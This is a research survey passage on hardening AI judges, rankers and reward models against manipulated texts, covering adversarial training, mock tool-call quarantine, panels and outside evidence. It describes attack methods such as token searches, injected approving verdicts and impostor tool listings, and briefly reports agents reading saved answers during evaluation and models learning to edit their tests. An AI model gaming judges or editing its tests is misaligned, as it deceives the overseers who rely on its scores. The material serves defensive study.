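Adversarial training changes the judging model itself so that manipulated texts no longer score higher, whereas a detector leaves the model's scores as they are and tries to catch those texts separately. Adversarial training also lets researchers test whether a defense that helps rankers also helps reward models, which would suggest that the two share a weakness.

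### Penalizing the manipulated copy

For each text *x* in the training data, developers make a copy *x′* with a change that shouldn't help it, such as a typo or an irrelevant sentence. They then add a squared hinge penalty to the ordinary training loss:

*max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²*

If the original scores 2.0 and the copy 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If the copy scores 3.0, the penalty is 1, and if it scores 2.0 or less, there is no penalty. A weight *w* sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss, which rewards the model for scoring good texts higher than bad ones. Without the ordinary loss, the model could avoid every penalty by giving all texts the same score.

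This only makes sense if the change doesn't improve the text. Adding an irrelevant sentence is a safe choice, but adding statistics or quotations, which were among the most effective edits in *GEO-BENCH*, sometimes helps the reader. A model trained never to reward them would also ignore useful facts.

Tamber and colleagues compared five kinds of training on a retriever with about 110 million parameters, a reranker with 0.6 billion and a reward model with 3 billion:

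- *Typos and word edits.* A program inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words.
- *Gradient-guided swaps.* The slopes used in token search pick a replacement token that should raise the score.
- *Embedding shifts.* The text stays the same, but the vectors that represent its tokens move a small distance in the direction that most increases the ordinary loss. The model trains on both the original and the shifted vectors.
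- *Inserted content.* The copy contains an unrelated sentence. For retrievers and rerankers, some irrelevant passages also get the query itself, with a penalty if they then outscore a relevant passage.
- *Paraphrases.* A language model rewords the text, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two scores in either direction.

Each copy used in training differs from the original by a single edit, but an attacker in the tests could make hundreds of edits and keep the ones that worked.

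### Protection that doesn't carry over

The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded after each kind of training, at medium strength. A typo attack succeeds if an edited bad text beats the good ones. A sentence attack succeeds if an inserted sentence raises a good text's score at all.

| Training | Reranker, typos | Reranker, sentences | Reward model, typos | Reward model, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
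| Ordinary | 94.2% | 21.1% | 93.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word edits | 75.6% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 21.8% | 73.7% | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 91.1% | 20.1% | 89.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted content | 96.2% | 0.20% | 85.0% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 21.1% | 92.7% | 2.23% |
| First four combined | 80.8% | 0.32% | 62.7% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker on typos made it slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences, and training it on inserted content made it slightly more vulnerable to typos. Training on gradient-guided swaps, the usual basis for hardening chatbots against jailbreaks, barely changed its vulnerability to inserted sentences. A ranker hardened against garbled strings may therefore still be vulnerable to an advertisement pasted into a relevant page.

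Combining the methods avoided most of this problem. It cut the success rate of inserted sentences on the retriever from 31.2% to 10.4%, and the models performed about as well on their ordinary tasks as before. Average ranking quality rose slightly for the retriever and the reranker, while the reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

These results are mixed evidence that rankers and reward models share a weakness. The same training methods worked on all three models against the attacks they targeted, but training on an attack would probably reduce its success on almost any model. Whether the protection extended to other attacks is more informative, and this differed between the models. Training on inserted content gave the reward model some protection against typos, more than training on embedding shifts did, but gave the reranker none. Again, the models'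 size or architecture could explain this difference just as well as their role.

### Long searches still succeed

The combined models still lost most contests against a persistent attacker. The next table gives the success rate of three kinds of search, with the average number of steps in brackets. Each search had up to 512 steps, and failed searches count as 512 in the average. In the last kind, a second language model suggests replacement words that fit the context.

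| Model | Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible-word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |
| Retriever | Combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
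| Reward model | Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Training mostly made attacks slower. Failed searches account for part of the increase in steps, but successful typo attacks on the reward model also took longer, roughly 136 steps instead of 68.

None of the training methods used plausible-word swaps, so these swaps test the models against an unfamiliar attack. The swaps succeeded at least 88% of the time against every version of every model, including the most strongly trained ones. They also produce the most readable text of the three attacks, which makes them harder to catch with a perplexity filter.

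The number of texts an attacker must get scored still matters in practice. At 256 variants per step, the average typo attack on the combined reward model involved about 71,000 scored texts, compared with 25,000 before. A seller who has to submit each version to a live shop couldn't get even 25,000 scored, but someone with a copy of the model could score all 71,000.

A weak test can make a model trained to resist attacks look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever that they had trained strongly against typos. Their shorter search, which tried up to 64 variants at each of 128 steps, succeeded 9% of the time against this retriever and 72% of the time against the ordinary one. Their full search succeeded 78% of the time against the typo-trained retriever and nearly 100% of the time against the ordinary one.

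### Using a hardened reward model in training

A chatbot in training doesn't run any of these searches, so Tamber and colleagues also tested the hardened reward models in their intended use. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from either an ordinary reward model of the same size or one that had undergone combined adversarial training, and tried two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

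The chatbots trained with hardened reward models tended to drift less. Their answers were also slightly better according to Gemini 3 Flash, which compared the chatbots on a scale from −2 to 2. This suggests that they didn't drift less merely because the rewards pushed them less effectively. The average advantage over the chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model was 0.07 points with the weaker drift penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one. With medium-strength adversarial training and the stronger drift penalty, for example, the chatbot trained with the hardened model won 46% of comparisons and lost 40%.

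These differences are statistically significant but small, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided every comparison. About 42% of the test questions came from Arena-Hard, where Wang, Hao and colleagues suspected that the usual judge rewarded the same tricks their models had learned in training. Human readers would have provided a better test, because Gemini 3 Flash may share some weaknesses with the reward models. If it does, the comparison could miss some of the damage from reward hacking, or some of the benefit of preventing it.

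### Training an attacker to find bad answers

All five methods start from changes that the researchers thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to discover bad answers that a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, has to distinguish overrated answers from good ones without asking a person each time. It uses a second reward model for this. If *s₁* is the score from the target and *s₂* the score from the second model, the attacking policy's reward for an answer *x* is

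*s₁(x) − λ·s₂(x), if s₁(x) > T*

*s₁(x) − C, otherwise*

The threshold *T* is the target's average score for an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same question, and the constant *C* keeps the second case worse than the first. The policy therefore has to write text that the target scores above *T* and the second model scores as low as possible. Bukharin and colleagues set *λ* between 8 and 12, so lowering the second model's score counts for far more than raising the target's score further.

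This works only if disagreement between reward models indicates low quality. In a test that used a third reward model as a proxy for true quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attacker's answers but −0.05 for ordinary ones. Large disagreements are therefore useful for finding bad answers, but small ones provide almost no information about quality.

The attack worked on three large reward models. The researchers paired the attacker's answers with ordinary ones and asked four people which answer in each pair was better, without telling them how each answer was produced. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the answer that people thought was worse.

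| Reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary training continued too long | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the question |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

Each rate comes from about 50 comparisons. When Llama 405B replaced the human judges, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may also fool the judges. That seems especially likely for Llama 405B, which belongs to the same model family as the reward model.

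Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, as expected given how different their weaknesses were. A developer therefore probably can't harden a reward model by training it on bad answers found by attacking someone else's.

To harden a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an attacker's answer marked as rejected. They retrained the model from scratch, attacked the new version and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained with the hardened model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that developers can train for longer before training starts to do harm.

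But they hardened only 8-billion-parameter models, so it's unknown whether the method can repair the three large ones. The process also took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting chatbots worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar. *AdvJudge-Zero*'s hardened judges had the same problem when most of their training strings were of two kinds.

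If one attacker can no longer fool a reward model, a different attacker still might. Adv-RM misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. It also searches only among answers that a chatbot would write, but scrambled text can score highly too. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose scrambled output outscored GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time on a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model.

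### Other ways to find the failures

Later methods try to avoid using a second reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a model trained to write good answers. At each step, they choose among its most likely next tokens, mainly for a low reward score, which produces good answers that the reward model underrates. They produce bad answers that it overrates by using a model trained on reversed preferences and choosing tokens mainly for a high score. They then add the answers that the reward model misjudged to its training data, with the correct preference.

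Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on text with padding, capital letters, repeated phrases or misspellings, using two datasets on safety and helpfulness. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, on models including Mistral 7B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The search hadn't aimed at any of these four changes, so some protection carried over to new kinds of edit. But all four are fairly superficial, and the test didn't involve an attacker who could keep trying.

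There is also some evidence that defenses can carry over more broadly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious answers. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This may differ from Tamber and colleagues' results because the auditor learns from answers a policy writes to exploit the reward, and those answers may have more in common with each other than typos and inserted sentences do. But an auditor of this kind could be attacked too, since token search has already beaten another classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

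Finding failures is easier where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, than for a product description or a cover letter, where no such check exists. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution instead of the whole. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model learns to write wrong steps that the reward model accepts, while the reward model learns to reject them. Automatic mathematical checks decide which steps are wrong, so the method needs neither human labels nor a second reward model. Models that solved problems with the help of this reward model were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the best earlier trained reward model.

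### Larger models

Most of the hardened models so far are small, and size alone doesn't seem to make a reward model robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork reward models that, as far as they know, had no adversarial training. Typo attacks succeeded against 86% of answers on the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% on the 3-billion and 84% on the 8-billion. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded most often on the largest model.

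*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models with up to 20 billion parameters on 1,203 pairs of good and manipulated answers. In most pairs, which concerned law, policy and compliance, the manipulated answer kept the good one's length and structure but had a single fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, and the largest did worse than two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

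They compared ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs with a direct edit to the reward model. The score of such a reward model is a weighted sum, *w·h*, of the numbers in its final internal state *h*. For each kind of manipulation, Liu and colleagues took the pairs that had fooled the model and averaged the change in *h* from the good answer to the manipulated one. With one kind of manipulation, this gives a direction *v* of length 1, and the edited weights are

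*w′ = w − α·(w·v)·v*

When *α* is 1, moving along *v* no longer affects the score. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, which turn the advantage into a penalty. At 1.25, a movement that used to add one point subtracts a quarter of a point. When there are several kinds of manipulation, the edit removes all their directions together.

| Average share of pairs where the good answer wins | Original | Better fine-tuning mix | Edited weights |
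|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of manipulation used for the repair | 62% | 70% | 86% |
| Other kinds | 80% | 82% | 81% |

These averages come from the paper's results for each model, and they show a slightly larger gain from editing than the 21.1 points stated in the text. Editing worked much better than fine-tuning on the manipulations it targeted but made almost no difference to the others. Liu and colleagues count that as a success because the edit did no harm on the other manipulations, but it also means that developers would have to identify each new kind of manipulation before they could remove it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to fine-tuning, which used only about 160 manipulated pairs, whereas Tamber and colleagues made an altered copy of every text in each training batch.

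Model size may matter more with adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as recognizing spam. Larger models needed fewer manipulated examples to become robust, although each example took more computing time.

The researchers then measured how much computing an attacker needed to keep the same success rate as the defender used more for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its computing, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. If the attacker's computing grew with the square root of the defender's, for instance, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that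 it could eventually reverse, but the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

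## Decision procedures that rely less on the text

Many operators can't retrain the model they use because it belongs to another company. They still control the rest of the decision procedure, including how candidate texts enter the prompt, how much depends on a single verdict, and what evidence they consider besides the text.

### Candidate texts inside a mock tool call

In OpenAI's published rules for its models, the operator's system message outranks the user's message, and tool outputs have no authority. A simple way to protect a judge might therefore be for the operator to present the candidate text as the output of a simulated tool call, so that any command in the text comes from the least trusted role.

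In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) expected judges to be harder to fool when the candidate text was wrapped in a mock tool call. They compared three layouts on seven models. The first put everything in a single user message, the second moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and the third also wrapped the candidate text in a mock tool call. They also tested the second and third layouts with a warning that the text was untrusted.

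Depending on the task, an attack succeeded if the judge marked an arithmetic answer correct, rated an answer at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, or preferred an answer outright to one from o3-mini. Each search had seven turns to find one fixed text that would succeed on every question, with feedback from 20 questions after each turn. Three attacking models each ran six searches against every combination of judge, task and layout, so that no layout would look safe only because the attacks had been developed against another. The researchers tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions. The table shows average success rates on the arithmetic task.

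| Judge | One message | System message | Mock tool call | System message, warning | Mock tool call, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
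| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between a tool-call layout and an ordinary one. The tool-call layout clearly made attacks more successful in 29 of them and less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

The winning texts typically repeated the approving verdict and claimed that someone had already verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to trust tool results during training, because a search result or a program's output is usually more reliable than the user's beliefs. Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs role tags could explain why the wrapper didn't help, but not why it did harm.

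Putting the warning in the system message worked very well for GPT-5.4, but the warning was unreliable overall. It clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and hurt in 3.

The standard script for the 1-to-10 task reads the first rating in the judge's reply, so an attack can succeed by getting the judge to repeat a 10 early on, even if the judge concludes with a 1. Reading the last rating instead often greatly lowered attacks' success rates, though the tool call still did worse in 11 of 18 comparisons. Setting reasoning to medium cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini with the tool call from 97% to 27%, but nobody searched for new attacks on the reasoning judge.

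Comparing two answers was the safest format. Without the tool call, attacks on most judges succeeded less than 10% of the time, probably because a worthless text has to beat a real answer. This result offers little reassurance about writers who add a sentence to an already decent answer.

Operators can change the prompt in all five settings, and doing so costs almost nothing to run. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues reports that the choice of prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. It is hard to predict whether a template will make a judge more or less robust, so operators need to test each one on their own judge, with attacks aimed at that template.

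### Rewriting every candidate text

An operator can also lessen the effect of wording by having a language model rewrite every candidate text in one plain style, or reduce each to the same fixed fields. A plain rewrite removed nearly all of BITE's gains, and separate fields for a tool's limits made praise less effective on GPT-5.4-nano.

Fields help only if the operator chooses them. In their tests of tool metadata, Li and colleagues offered agents software issue-reporting tools that took the same inputs in different layouts. In at least 93% of trials, models chose a tool with separate inputs over one that grouped them in a single object. A shared template would remove that difference, but someone would have to write an adapter for every tool.

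Removing information doesn't make an agent neutral either. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced the descriptions and inputs of equivalent tools with random strings. The two models they tested then chose among the tools less evenly than before, apparently relying on whatever cues remained.

Rewriting does not remove false claims. The rewriting model copies an invented degree into the education field along with the real ones, and the degree may look more credible there than in a boastful paragraph. That model also reads the original text, so a planted command could target it instead of the judge.

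The method suits tools, products and résumés, and requires one model call per text. It suits essays poorly because style is part of what the examiner assesses. In training, it would hide the difference between clear and muddled answers, so the policy would get no reward for writing clearly.

### Shuffling and drawing lots

Shuffling the list of tools before each decision prevents any vendor from benefiting from a permanent first place. This requires no extra model calls, but whichever tool comes first in a given decision still has an advantage. To cancel that advantage within one decision, the operator can ask the model once for each rotation of the list and pool the answers, which takes five calls for five tools.

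Blankenstein and colleagues measured how much preference remains when the order is balanced. They assembled ten groups of five tools that could do the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. If *Pᵢ* is the share of choices that tool *i* gets and *K* is the number of tools, the bias is

*½ · Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|*

Bias here is the share of choices that would have to move for all tools to be chosen equally often. If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, the bias is 0.4. Across seven models, the average bias between tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Bias between list positions, calculated the same way, ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Shuffling the list can remove only the position bias.

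Their remedy separates the question of which tools can do the job from the question of which one to use:

1. A small model, Qwen3 14B, reads the request and the tool descriptions and lists every tool that can do the job.
2. A program draws one of these tools at random.
3. The agent receives only that tool.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the bias between tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position bias fell from 0.422 to 0.079. In a separate test with eight tools per request, 99.6% of the tools that the filter kept were suitable. The filter kept 89% of all suitable tools, but only 77% when just two of the eight were suitable, so some vendors with suitable tools could not be chosen.

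Blankenstein and colleagues didn't test the method against vendors who were trying to win. It should work well against boasting, since a boast can't earn a tool more than an equal share of the draw. ToolTweak's 81% would fall back to about 20% if all five tools passed the filter. But the filter relies on the same descriptions, so a false claim of ability would get a useless tool into the draw, and this kind of claim hurt buyers in the Gemini markets. A vendor could also list one tool under ten names to get ten chances in the draw.

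The draw also gives better tools no advantage over the others that pass, so it suits interchangeable services such as weather forecasts. An employer could in principle draw lots among qualified applicants, but a draw would not work for grading or training, where every text needs its own score.

### Panels of different judges

A panel averages the scores of several models or takes a majority vote. It is available in all five settings and multiplies the cost by the number of judges. How much it helps depends on how many errors the judges share. If *J* judges have equally large errors, with an average correlation *r* between any two, their average is as accurate as that of

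*J / (1 + (J − 1) · r)*

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that classified pairs of sentences. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. Five judges already provided 90% of the nine-judge value. Hossain and colleagues put the value of their ten small judges at 3.5.

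For product labels, the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

The evidence is mixed on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, where the best judge scored 71.8%, but 77.7% on another, where the best judge scored 84.2%. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge. An operator without correct answers to compare against may not know which judge is best, which is a reason to use a panel even where the best judge would do better.

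Those tests used honest texts. The earlier example with 25 equally good versions suggests what to expect for optimized texts. With five judges, the expected gain in the panel's average score depends on whether the writer picked the version that scored highest with one judge or with the whole panel.

| Correlation between judges | Gain on one judge used alone | Gain on the panel, version picked with one judge | Gain on the panel, version picked with the whole panel |
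|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

These are calculations, not measurements, but they suggest that a panel protects much better when writers can't query all of it.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* and a 2026 thesis by its co-author Maloyan, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, report the main measurements. An evolutionary search wrote texts that fooled Gemma 3 4B 73.8% of the time. Against mixed committees that decided by majority vote, the texts succeeded 26.8% of the time with five models and 19.3% with seven. Part of the drop comes from adding better judges, since GPT-4 alone was fooled only 45.7% of the time. It is unclear whether the search received the committees' votes as feedback, and a search that did would probably have found stronger attacks.

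In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used a whole panel of judges to select texts. A small model wrote up to 32 answers to each arithmetic problem, and they selected the answer with the highest average score. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they overrated the selected answer less. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The test was small, and fewer than half of the problems had a correct answer among those the model wrote.

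Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every judge overrates a text by one point, the scores are the same as if the text were one point better. The operator needs evidence from outside the panel to tell the difference.

### Evidence the writer can't edit

What counts as outside evidence differs between the settings, and most of it costs more than another model call.

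| Evidence | Where it is available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verified provider | Tools, shop listings, web pages | A registry and software that enforces it |
| Record of past results | Tools, products | Repeated trials, and a disadvantage for newcomers |
| Checked credentials | Résumés, some product claims | Staff time for every check |
| Running the answer | Code and mathematics, in grading and training | Writing the tests and isolating them from the model |

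Identity matters when agents choose tools. The MCP standard doesn't require servers to prove who runs them (Shen, Toyoda and Leung 2026, *MCP-38*), so an attacker can offer a copy of somebody else's tool. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave agents a legitimate tool for fetching datasets and an impostor. They tested all twelve combinations of two kinds of name, three kinds of description and two kinds of input format, with 50 trials per combination for each model. The table shows how often agents called the impostor in six of these combinations.

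| Impostor's name | Description | Inputs | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Claims approval | Compatible | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |
| Copied | Unrelated | Incompatible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Copied | Copied | Incompatible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
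| Copied | Copied | Compatible | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Copied | Claims approval | Compatible | 26% | 100% | 70% | 96% | 100% |

Copying only a provider's name almost never worked, but copying its full listing fooled three models every time. The 100% rate is odd because an agent that can't tell two listings apart should pick each about half the time. Something else, such as the order of the list, probably decided these cases. Full copies are still a practical danger because an agent that reads only the listings can't tell which provider is real.

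Claude Sonnet 5 mostly avoided the full copy by asking the user which tool to use, which it did in 94% of trials. Asking is safer than guessing, but it interrupts the user, who may not know the answer either.

Anbiaee and colleagues recommend signed tool listings and identifiers tied to a verified provider, but they didn't test a defense. These measures should add little computing time, since Maloyan's system for signing tool calls adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Running a registry and checking who is entitled to register would take more work.

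Verifying who made a claim doesn't establish whether it is true, so it wouldn't have stopped the sellers in *Toolflation* from exaggerating. It does let the operator attach a track record to whoever made the claim. Published records of what each tool returned would have exposed those sellers, but Tang and colleagues had to run 7,200 trials to establish what 20 tools could do.

An employer screening résumés can set applicants a work test or ask universities to confirm their degrees. Both take staff time, so most employers will check only a shortlist. Selection for the shortlist still depends on the résumé text, and the later checks don't help an honest applicant who lost a place to a liar.

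Executing code or checking a proof with a program comes closest to measuring quality directly, because confident prose doesn't change the result. But the model may exploit the test instead of solving the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files during an evaluation and found answers saved from earlier runs. The models that Redwood Research trained had learned to edit their tests. Developers therefore have to keep the tests and stored answers where the model can't access them. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to check, and a program can't check a cover letter or a piece of fiction by running it.

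### Penalties for manipulation

Conferences and shops can also punish manipulation after it happens. When ICML rejected 497 papers, it was penalizing reviewers who had used language models, not authors who had planted prompts.

A penalty deters a writer only if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Unlike an enthusiastic tone, hidden text is good evidence of intent, so an employer or conference can reasonably punish it. A shop also has to know who its sellers are, or a banned seller can return the next day under a new name.
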